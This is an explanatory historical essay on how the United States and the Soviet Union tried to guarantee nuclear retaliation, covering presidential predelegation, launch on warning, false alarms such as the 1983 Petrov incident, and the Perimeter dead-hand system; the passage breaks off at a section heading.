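# Predelegation, Launch on Warning and Dead-Hand Systems: How Nuclear States Tried to Guarantee Retaliation

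## Why presidents gave commanders advance authority to launch

Nuclear deterrence is the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if an attacker believes that retaliation will come even after a first strike, which might hit the capital. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both tried to guarantee that it would. American presidents authorized senior officers in advance to use nuclear weapons. Both states prepared to launch missiles before incoming warheads could land, and the Soviet Union built a system for ordering retaliation after its leaders were dead. These measures make it less likely that a justified order will fail to get through, but they also create new ways for a war to start by mistake.

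The political scientist Peter Feaver named the underlying conflict the always/never dilemma. A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate order arrives, even after a surprise attack, and never to work otherwise. The same equipment and people must meet both demands, so a lock that stops a rogue officer also stops a loyal one who has a proper order but no code. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter on nuclear precedents for cyber conflict, Feaver and Geers add a demand for firm civilian control and call the problem a trilemma.

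Governments answer the dilemma in two broad styles. Under assertive control, central leaders restrict the use of weapons through codes, guards and orders that only they can issue. Under delegative control, lower-ranking officers hold weapons they are able to fire, and sometimes have the authority to fire them. Narang (2020) expects some smaller nuclear powers to change style as a crisis unfolds, because they cannot risk their forces failing at the worst point. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, sees danger in such a change, because escalation becomes more likely when lower commanders can use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, even if neither side crosses a declared red line.

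*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the written U.S. rule that the president alone decides on nuclear use to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Yet from the mid-1950s, presidents secretly predelegated part of that authority, meaning they gave it to commanders in advance for use under stated conditions.

### The order has to survive as well as the missiles

For about twenty-five years, American strategists judged their safety mainly by how many missiles, bombers and submarines would survive a Soviet surprise attack, and whether the surviving weapons could do enough damage in return to make the attack pointless. But a missile crew fires only when ordered to, so someone with the authority to give that order must still be alive, know roughly what has happened, and have a working link to the crew.

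Blair (1985), in *Strategic Command and Control*, argued that counting weapons left out the weakest part of the force, the command system. This system consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and orders a launch. Bruce Blair had served as a Minuteman launch control officer, one of the Air Force officers who would have received the order and fired the land-based missiles. He traced the command system's development over three decades and found it still vulnerable to improving Soviet weapons and to the disturbances that large nuclear explosions cause. After a surprise attack, it might be unable to reach the people who decide or the units that carry out their orders.

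An attacker could therefore prevent retaliation without destroying the missiles, by killing the leaders or cutting their communications before they could order it. Strategists call such an attack decapitation. Grier, in *Strategic command and control, redefining the nuclear threat*, a review of Blair's book and another on the subject, put the number of warheads needed at "perhaps as few as 250", at a time when the Soviet Union had thousands. Blair concluded that if a first strike could prevent American retaliation, Soviet leaders who thought war was coming had a reason to strike first, and that buying more American missiles would not remove that reason. Blair wanted quick repairs to the system and, in the long run, a force able to delay its retaliation for at least a day.

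The physicist Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense, described weaknesses in the American command system in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (Carter, 1985). A missile from a submarine just off the coast could reach the airstrip of the president's flying command post within ten minutes of launch, and the crew needed several minutes to board, start the engines, taxi and take off. The land-based transmitters that normally reached American submarines would be easy to destroy. A single explosion several hundred kilometres up could cover the whole country with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that damages electronics. About a tenth of spending on strategic forces went to command and communications.

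Carter also worked through an example in which a limited Soviet attack draws a limited American reply and the war then stops, as the theory of the time predicted. Eight steps have to go right in sequence, from the Soviet forces carrying out the attack as planned, through American sensors reading it correctly, to a Soviet order to stand down. If each step has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the American order reaches the forces as intended with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, and the war ends as planned with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. Carter chose the 10 percent arbitrarily, so these figures are not estimates, but they show that a sequence of fairly reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole.

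However, Carter was less pessimistic than Blair. Since 1961 the Air Force had kept at least one command plane in the air around the clock with a general on board, and the Soviet Union had no way to target it in flight. Submarines could wait for their orders. This affects the last step of Blair's argument, because a Soviet leader would have had to stake the country on a few hundred warheads silencing the American force, when they only *might* do so. The temptation to strike would have been real mainly for a leader already convinced that an American attack was coming.

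Allowing a few generals to act without the president costs almost nothing compared with buying more planes and tougher transmitters, and the United States had been doing it for nearly thirty years by the time Blair's book came out.

### What Eisenhower signed

Most of the public evidence comes from papers that the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, pressed the government to declassify. The Archive published the first batch in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Large parts of the instructions remain secret, but enough has been released to trace how they came about.

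Dwight Eisenhower began with air defence, where the case was easiest because a bomber close to an American city leaves no time to consult the president. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, recounted in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that in April 1956 the president authorised the use of nuclear weapons against air attack over the United States and its coastal zones, under specified conditions. That spring the council's basic policy paper also gained a sentence allowing the president to authorise nuclear use in advance more generally, which is reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*.

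A year later, *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smith and Bowie, 1957) advised the secretary of state to accept plans that would let the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack had cut off the president. On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower signed a wider authorization, which covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It could not take effect until he approved instructions written by the State and Defense Departments. That took two and a half years, partly because he kept finding fault with the drafts.

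In June 1958 Eisenhower objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", according to minutes quoted in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, worried that allies would hear of the plan and try to restrict American weapons on their soil. In December the president asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy had used nuclear weapons. His adviser Gordon Gray explained that they covered any attack, nuclear or otherwise, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President, and Department of State*.

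Eisenhower then wondered whether, if an enemy submarine hit an aircraft carrier with two torpedoes, the commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to save the rest of the fleet. He also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the sort of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. The deputy secretary of defense assured him that the paper set out only principles and that each commander would get separate instructions. Eisenhower dropped the point and kept the paper to study.

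In late 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that gave advance launch authority to the heads of Strategic Air Command, Atlantic Command and European Command. Feaver and Geers count up to seven commanders, all three- or four-star officers, who held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. According to the National Security Archive (2001), the secretary of defense could also order retaliation if the president and his successors were out of reach.

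The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed the commander of Strategic Air Command to act only "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a presidential decision. The conditions for retaliation were tighter. A nuclear attack on the United States had to have occurred, the commander had to confirm it through procedures the president had approved, and communications had to have failed. The authority lapsed as soon as anyone could reach the president or a successor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the commander to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. The enemy had to be attacking "major" forces with the evident aim of destroying them as a fighting force, which excluded small clashes.

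McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, set out the limits most plainly five years later, in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). He wrote it after Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, had talked about predelegation during the campaign. Lyndon Johnson had publicly denied that any such authority existed, although that March he had approved instructions that were essentially Eisenhower's. Bundy had advised a statement in case Eisenhower accused Johnson of deception, but according to the National Security Archive, Johnson never corrected the record.

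| Situation | Duty to reach the president | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US by air or through space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None, on the same condition | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
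| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

The last line in this table, the rule for forces abroad, is probably the most dangerous. It let an officer in the middle of a battle use nuclear weapons first if he judged an assault to be "major", whereas retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States required such an attack to have occurred. Lay had already found problems in the 1958 draft. A single submarine trying to slip into a large American port counted as an attack. Commanders could assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet or Chinese side, although Lay pointed out that a submarine involved in fighting in the Middle East might belong to another country. And "defence" with long-range weapons against bases inside the Soviet bloc could look exactly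 like retaliation.

The air-defence rule also has critics. The National Security Archive, drawing on a history by Christopher Bright, suggests that the supposedly mild air-defence weapons may have been among the most dangerous in the arsenal, because the military had spread them so widely under advance authority.

### How authority spread downward

Eisenhower had insisted that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions. But the 1957 authorization already allowed the authority to be extended to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. The president did not want that to happen without his specific approval.

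In the Pacific, launch authority seems to have been passed further down the chain of command. Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, describes this in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). Admiral Harry Felt, the head of Pacific Command, had his headquarters in Hawaii, which lost radio contact with Washington for part of every day. A rule that took effect whenever the president was out of reach was therefore relevant every day, even in peacetime. Felt's own subordinates, on ships and at bases in the western Pacific, also regularly lost contact with Hawaii, so he gave the next level of command, typically two-star officers, the same authority under similar conditions. Ellsberg was writing more than half a century after the events, so the details call for some caution. But the mechanism is easy to believe, because every argument for giving a commander authority in case he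 loses contact with his superior also applies one level down.

The instructions never allowed a commander to launch just because he was out of contact; they also required an attack. But one passage of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's text for Atlantic Command is troubling because it let the commander treat silence as evidence of an attack. He was to use all available means to find out whether an attack had taken place, and to arrange every possible channel beforehand. Only after establishing that communications were impossible could he "assume that an attack has occurred" on the United States. These steps were a safeguard, but silence is almost no evidence of an attack if a headquarters is about as likely to go silent in peacetime as after one. The declassified version omits several pages, which may have contained further requirements.

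### Locks, and the case against delay

The first barrier against unauthorised use was civilian custody. The Atomic Energy Commission held the weapons and released them to the armed forces. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Eisenhower recalled that this was to prevent some military man from using them to start a war. The barrier weakened as the weapons moved to bases near the likely fighting. The always/never dilemma came up at the December 1958 meeting, when Eisenhower complained of a growing lack of control. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, conceded that dispersal weakened control but replied that weapons kept elsewhere might not arrive in time.

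Under John F. Kennedy, the government turned to the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right combination. Papers in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* date the effort to add these locks to 1962 and 1963, first for weapons in NATO and then with a proposal for the Minuteman missile.

Locks and predelegation work against each other. Feaver and Geers point out that predelegation is meant for when a commander has lost all contact with the political leadership, so the commander must already hold everything needed to issue a valid order, including the codes. A commander with this authority could therefore make an unauthorised launch look authorised to all subordinates. Locks still protect a weapon from thieves and from its own crew, but not from a commander who has the codes.

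In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy, the new president, that a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they stayed in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, argued that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide on the response. Fourteen months later, according to the National Security Archive, McNamara recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions. So far as anyone knows, he had not found an answer to his own objection. He probably recommended approval because nobody had offered another quick way to keep retaliation possible if Washington was destroyed.

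### The Furtherance revision

By 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. On 14 October 1968, the secretary of defense, Clark Clifford, asked Johnson to change them. The White House's *Notes of the President's Meeting with Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford* (1968) records that the standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack on the United States had killed the president or nobody could find him. The orders applied regardless of which country had attacked, and even if the attack was small or accidental. Clifford proposed allowing the response to be limited or directed at only one country, requiring a conventional response to a conventional attack, and giving commanders two documents instead of one. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, said of the existing orders, "This was dangerous." The service chiefs agreed to the changes,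 and Johnson approved them the next day.

Four years earlier Bundy had described the authorised retaliation to Johnson as an attack on the Soviet Union, and had not mentioned China. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, infers that the 1964 instructions contained no explicit order to spare China. Burr acknowledges that some points remain unclear, including why the change came so late and what a "limited" response would have involved. Still, the episode is strong evidence for one objection to predelegation, which is that instructions written in advance continue to reflect the assumptions of the year they were written, and get little criticism because only a handful of people may read them.

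The revision did not reduce the number of people involved. The orders that followed in November specified how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if the commander was unavailable.

### Does it make war less likely?

The case for predelegation is that an enemy gains much less from a decapitation strike if killing the president no longer prevents retaliation. A president who trusts the arrangement also has less reason to launch within minutes on an uncertain warning, because commanders could still retaliate if he were killed. Feaver and Geers add that the alternatives are worse. The legal line of succession runs through officials who know little about nuclear war and might well die in the same attack. Even Johnson's staff got the succession wrong. Notes from March 1964, when there was no vice president, have the power passing to McNamara, although the Speaker of the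 House was next in line. Predelegation keeps formal authority with elected leaders, can be as narrow as the president likes, and ends when contact is restored. *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* summarises the law as allowing the president to delegate the decision to officers in the chain of command "virtually without limitation".

But predelegation lets more people start a nuclear war, and the safeguard is their character. Eisenhower trusted his commanders. One of the best known was Curtis LeMay, who told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack he would "knock the shit out of them" before they left the ground. No version of the instructions permitted such a first strike. Returning control to civilians would also be harder in the middle of a war than it looks on paper. Feaver and Geers think predelegation makes escalation partly automatic,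 as in the mobilisations of 1914 and the Soviet dead-hand system.

Secrecy further weakens the argument for deterrence. Ellsberg found it paradoxical that Washington hid the policy, because an enemy who does not know that the generals can retaliate still has reason to kill the president. The policy was hidden so well that in 1976 a retired vice admiral, Gerald Miller, told Congress he seriously doubted Eisenhower had ever made such delegations. Soviet planners may have guessed the truth. But to the extent that the secret held, the United States accepted the risks of predelegation and gave up much of the benefit.

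It is unclear whether or when predelegation ended. The government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of the authority in 1976, but Blair's research, as the National Security Archive reports it, indicates that predelegation lasted at least through the late 1980s. In 2020 Blair wrote that Bill Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, had quietly rolled it back around 1993 without collecting the codes the military held. The *Washington Post*'s sources thought in 1998 that some elements survived. In 2012 Burr could not establish whether predelegation continued or whether plans to protect the president's successors had replaced it. The Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on nuclear strategy, which Knight-Boyle quotes, reaffirms that the president is the sole authority for nuclear use, but the same rule was in force when Eisenhower signed his instructions, so it does not settle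 whether predelegation continues.

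## Launching on warning, before the first warhead lands

Launch on warning has the president decide whether to retaliate in the minutes after sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands. This keeps the decision with the president, whereas predelegation leaves it to officers who may have to act after the president is dead. The order goes out while the capital still has working communications, and the missiles leave their silos before the enemy can destroy them, but the president has to trust the sensors.

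### Half an hour at most

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Infrared satellites can detect its hot exhaust almost at once, and radars pick it up later. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, the arms-control analyst Pavel Podvig (2006) calculated that in most scenarios the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radars about 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact.

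Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, then have to judge whether the attack is real and to brief the president. Using a figure from Blair, Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, allows about 20 minutes between that briefing and the first impact. Sending the order and igniting the missiles takes five to ten of those minutes, so the president has perhaps ten to decide.

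Missiles from a submarine near the coast arrive much sooner than land-based ones. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”*, used estimates from the 1980s to model the time left for a decision. Their most likely value for an American president is about 20 minutes in an attack by land-based missiles and about three in a submarine attack. For a Russian leader facing a submarine attack, it is effectively zero. These estimates are rough, and their figure for land-based missiles is twice Ford's.

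In mid-1981 the Pentagon examined whether its command system could carry out a launch under attack, the American war-planning term for the option of launching on warning. In one scenario, the attacks on command posts and communications came 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. The report, which the National Security Archive (2019) quotes in a collection of declassified papers, said that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough" to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time.

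### How the option entered the war plan

Robert McNamara knew early on that launching on warning was possible. In November 1961 he told a senator that fifteen minutes of warning would be enough to convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. But when an Air Force general used launch on warning to argue for new satellites, McNamara was furious, according to a witness. He said that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary and Kennedy was president, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. National Security Council staff had already objected that a president can recall a bomber after a false alarm but not a missile.

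In 1968, Strategic Air Command planners worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the missile fields to keep the Minuteman missiles from launching. They concluded that launching on warning was "the best military answer", though "politically unacceptable", and expected the political objections to fade as sensors improved.

The sensors improved. In 1969 a White House analyst reported that half of the initial alerts from one type of long-range radar were false, but that a planned warning satellite might produce only one false alarm a year. The satellites went into service in the early 1970s. Blair, then a launch officer, recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, several years before it became a formal option in the war plan.

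The best case for the option came from Harold Brown, a physicist who advised on arms control in 1970 and later became Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense. Brown argued that a Soviet planner considering an attack on the American silos had to allow for the possibility that they would be empty when the warheads arrived. The attack would then have used up the Soviet Union's best missiles, destroyed nothing of value, and brought a full retaliation. This possibility could deter an attack even if the president had not committed to a prompt launch, as long as the planner could not rule one out. Brown therefore wanted the United States to be able to launch on warning, without necessarily wanting a doctrine of doing so, and he admitted that it was not a "sure tactic".

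This is a good argument, because the deterrent effect takes little to achieve and the president can always decline to launch. But it depends on the Soviet planner believing that a president might fire on what could be an error. Ford recounts that the strategist Herman Kahn doubted anyone would believe it. An official on Kissinger's staff had the opposite worry, that in a crisis the capability could push either side into acting too soon. American submarines could already retaliate if every silo was lost, so the extra deterrence may have been small.

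In a 1978 study, Brown's own department accepted that the option might strengthen deterrence, but objected that although a president could decide in a few minutes, "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Brown adopted the option as an interim measure until the missiles were less vulnerable. It entered the war plan on 1 October 1979, at first with Minuteman missiles only. The Joint Chiefs defined "launch under attack" the same way as "launch on warning". Blair noted that Strategic Air Command used the first term more narrowly, for the slightly later launch that predelegated commanders could order once they had confirmation of an attack.

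William Odom, an Army officer on the White House staff, wanted the option cancelled. He argued that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He also pointed out that many of the targets were Soviet silos that would already be empty, and that the first explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a second wave. His memo probably went no further than his boss.

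Under Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive, NSDD 13, the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it would leave Soviet planners very unsure of what it might do. Bombers could take off on warning, since they could turn back. Earlier that year the Pentagon had found that the command system would probably fail to deliver the launch order in time, so much of the option's value may have come from this uncertainty. Planners nevertheless expanded the option over the 1980s to include bombers and submarines.

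### Blair's argument about practice and policy

Blair (1993) argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* that it mattered much less than it seemed whether launch on warning was the policy or, as officials routinely told critics, only an option. American war plans required the destruction of a long list of Soviet targets, many of them urgent. After absorbing a first strike, the force would have lost too many missiles and too much of its command system to cover the list, so planners could meet the requirement only by planning to launch before the enemy warheads arrived. They built the procedures and trained the crews accordingly, until prompt launch became "the primary mode of command system operation" on both sides. Late in the Cold War, about 90 percent of the Minuteman force could launch within three minutes of receiving a valid order.

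Even a president who had never adopted launch on warning would have had only a few minutes to decide, with a command system that had been drilled for that response and was poorly prepared for any other. Blair did not claim that the generals would have overridden a president who wanted to wait.

Ford, a former State Department official, replies that both countries spent many billions on submarines and other forces able to survive an attack, which would make little sense if they had settled on launching before warheads landed. His argument holds for the weapons, but Blair's point was about the command system, and the declassified papers mostly support Blair on that. Planners wanted prompt launch in 1968, crews were practising it by 1972, and the Pentagon studies raised concerns about presidents being forced into it. It is much harder to know what a president would have done, since no American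 president is known to have faced a warning that NORAD had judged to be a real attack.

### What a single warning is worth

How much should a president believe a warning? The answer depends on how likely an attack was before the warning came, which statisticians call the prior probability. Suppose that a sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there is none. These figures are purely illustrative. If the prior is *p*, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of an attack after one warning as

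0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

| Prior probability of attack | After one warning | After a second, independent warning | After a second warning with the same cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (calm) | about 0.1% | about 9% | about 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 (severe crisis) | 50% | 99% | 50% |

In calm times, a warning from even a sensor this accurate is almost certainly false, because real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. In a crisis, the same warning is as likely to be true as false. A second warning multiplies the odds of a real attack by 99 if it comes from a sensor that fails for different reasons, but it adds no evidence if the same fault produced both warnings.

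The prior is also the least supported number in the calculation, because there is no record of nuclear attacks from which to estimate it. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* notes that probabilities based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy".

According to Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD's actual rule gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and a positive sign from any two justified high confidence. Strategic intelligence roughly meant how tense things were, so it would already be positive during a crisis, and one false alarm from one sensor could then be enough for high confidence. NORAD would have reported high confidence in the case that the illustrative example puts at 50 percent. In a crisis NORAD was also prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

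On 9 November 1979, a few weeks after Odom wrote his memo, screens at NORAD and other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a simulation that had got into the live warning system. The matching displays at several centres did not confirm the attack, because the false data came from a single source. Checking the satellites and radars directly helped expose the error, since they showed no attack.

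Silence from a good sensor is also evidence. With the figures above, a silent sensor lowers the odds of an attack 99-fold, which cancels one warning. Even with a prior of 1 in 100, a false display would raise the probability to 50 percent, a silent satellite would bring it back to 1 percent, and a silent radar would cut it to about 0.01 percent. The incident is therefore partly evidence against Odom's view, since the sensors he distrusted helped to expose the error. But it also supports his wider worry, because the officers needed time to check and a launch on warning leaves very little.

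Most alarms never got that far. Between 1977 and 1983 NORAD's staff held between 43 and 255 first-level conferences a year to look at possible missile launches, and at most two a year went on to the next level, a formal threat assessment. But Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated from NORAD's data in *Accidental Nuclear War* that, if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Leaders might still reject such an alarm, so this is not a 50 percent chance of war, but it is consistent with the calculation above, in which the danger is concentrated in crises.

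### Did the Soviet Union plan to launch on warning?

Blair thought the same pressures had pushed both superpowers towards prompt launch. According to Ford's account of the 1993 book, the Soviet Union first showed in 1982 that it could launch a missile on warning, and by 1988 it had practised doing so with sizeable forces.

In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) reports that a high-level Soviet commission settled a dispute between rival missile designers in the late 1960s by choosing to ride out an attack, which means absorbing it and retaliating with whatever survived. The commission considered launch on warning but rejected it because Soviet radars stood too close to the targets of an attack to detect incoming missiles early, and satellites could not add enough time. The Soviet Union also needed to hit far fewer targets than the United States did.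 In one document, the military assumed that only 15 percent of its mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets on American territory.

This matters for Blair's theory because the pressure he described came from a vulnerable command system combined with a long target list. The Soviet Union had a vulnerable command system, but if Podvig is right, a long target list was much less of a problem for it.

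If warned of an attack, the Soviet leader would have held a conference call with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could send a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to prepare to retaliate while an attack was still under way, though the launch order was still to come only after the first explosions. It hardened its missiles so that they could take off after nearby silos had been hit.

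Some of the disagreement comes from translation. Gennady Khromov, who had worked on Soviet weapons programmes since the 1960s, explained the terms in handwritten notes published on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Western writers often took *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* to mean launch on warning. Khromov wrote that it meant a strike launched after some warheads had landed, and that a strike launched before any impact was called *vstrechnyy udar*.

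Podvig has the better evidence on the peacetime rule. Khromov had been close to the decisions, and his account fits the geography. Blair conceded that launch on warning suited Moscow's collective leadership poorly. The evidence is less clear for a late Cold War crisis. Podvig accepts that the system could technically have launched on warning alone, and he wrote in his 2006 article that supporting such a launch in a crisis was almost certainly the main purpose of Russia's warning system. His later work puts much more weight on waiting for explosions. Both sides rely heavily on interviews and memoirs because hardly any Soviet documents on the subject are public.

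The dispute affects one of the best-known stories of the Cold War. On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In the usual version, as in NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, he may have prevented an all-out nuclear war.

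Petrov had good reasons to doubt the warning. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, and did not believe that the United States would start a war with a handful of missiles. The satellite system was new and unreliable, and the visual check did not confirm the launches. A later commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting, so the missiles on the screen all came from one fault and were not independent warnings. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

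But Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his silence would not have started a launch. The alarm had apparently already gone automatically to the General Staff through other command centres, which could also assess it. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) argues that the worst likely outcome was a preliminary command, after which the leaders would have waited for explosions that never came. This makes the night much less dangerous than the legend suggests, but a preliminary command would still have removed a safeguard during one of the tensest autumns of the Cold War, and nobody knows what would have happened next.

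Podvig concludes from such cases that a better warning system could raise the overall risk of a mistaken launch. It gives fewer false alarms, but the people who receive one are more likely to believe it. Soviet officers doubted their system because they knew it was poor, while American officers trusted theirs.

### Waiting a day

In 1985 Blair proposed the opposite of launch on warning, a policy of delayed retaliation he called "No Immediate Second Use". The United States would bind itself to the policy by making any response impossible for the first 24 hours. Leaders would have time to find out who had attacked and how badly, and they would recognize a false alarm when no explosions followed. Blair thought that preparing for a delayed response would alarm Moscow less than preparing to fight and win a long nuclear war, and would still be consistent with the basic American threat of devastating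 retaliation.

The plan would require a command system that could still reach the forces, above all the submarines, a day after an attack. The war plans could no longer depend on silo missiles, which an attacker might destroy in the first hour. Blair admitted that this would substantially change how the forces operated.

An obvious objection is that a guaranteed delay gives the attacker a day to hunt for the surviving commanders and transmitters. Critics raised another in the later debate over de-alerting (taking weapons off alert so that nobody can fire them quickly). Ford reports them as arguing that if leaders can reverse the delay, a crisis could set off a race to restore readiness, and whichever side finished first would have a reason to strike. They compare this race to 1914, when each army's mobilisation forced the others to mobilise. Each side would also be tempted to keep a few weapons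 secretly ready. Blair himself later conceded that forces could be prone to "breakneck re-alerting" in a crisis, and in 2010 the Obama administration cited the same danger when it kept its missiles on alert.

Podvig proposes taking missiles off alert secretly. An attacker who cannot tell which missiles are ready has to assume that all of them are, and there is no visible race to put missiles back on alert. Ford would rather strengthen the command system and leave the missiles as they are, so that a president would be able to wait but not forced to. This would provide much of the benefit of Blair's plan. But if Blair was right in 1993, planners will keep rehearsing a quick launch as long as they have the option, and a president who wants to wait may find that nobody has practised doing so.

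### Postures in 2026

The United States still appears to keep the option. The 2010 review left nearly all the country's land-based missiles on alert, and although Barack Obama asked for launch under attack to play a smaller part in planning, he did not change the alert posture. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, quotes official guidance directing the military to "retain the option of launching those forces promptly". Nothing made public since suggests that Washington has given it up.

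China has traditionally kept its nuclear forces at low readiness and promises never to use them first. For several years, the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have described a move towards launch on warning, supported by new satellites, radars and silo-based missiles. Beijing has published little to show how far this move has gone, or whether its leaders would launch before a warhead exploded. A launch on warning would formally break China's promise only if the warning was false.

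Russia now mentions the option openly. Its 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision added mass attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks this may be meant mainly to keep opponents guessing, since the geography that made the Soviet Union wait has not changed. Russia's early-warning satellites are in poor condition. According to headlines in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*, apparently three were working in March 2025, and by January 2026 the most hopeful headline was that they "may not be dead yet". Without them, Russia would depend on its radars alone, which detect an attack later, and would have no independent sensor to check them. Podvig's reasoning suggests that Russian officers probably know about these limits, which is the one reassurance.

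## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leaders were dead

If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders meant to wait for nuclear explosions on their own soil before retaliating, but the first explosions could easily have killed them. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which went on duty in January 1985, to get the launch order out even if that happened. Perimeter is the best-known dead-hand system, meaning one that can order retaliation when the leaders no longer can. People who worked on Soviet nuclear forces disagree about whether the version described in popular accounts, in which a computer would fire the whole arsenal by itself, ever existed.

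### Why Moscow wanted it

Soviet fear of decapitation grew in the late 1970s as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe, David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, said in a Daily Kos interview (2009). The missiles were accurate and would have arrived within minutes. Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee, reasoned that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. He is quoted in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon-funded collection of interviews by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995). His department regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night.

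American policy did little to calm these fears. Press accounts of PD-59, a directive Jimmy Carter signed in 1980, suggested the United States might attack Soviet leaders and command posts early in a war. Papers published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior figures in the Soviet military, intelligence services and Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use its 1983 exercises as cover for a first strike.

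The Soviet command system was also highly centralised. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2004 book that Podvig edited, says that an attack on the central command post and the top leaders could have prevented any retaliation. The generals also could not count on the leader to decide quickly. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he had to push a button in a 1972 exercise, and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?"

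Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chiefs of the General Staff on doctrine, described the always/never dilemma from the Soviet side. He told Hines and colleagues that the first task had been to prevent the unauthorised launch of nuclear weapons, and that "the next question was how to guarantee that they would be launched".

### From the bunker to the missile fields

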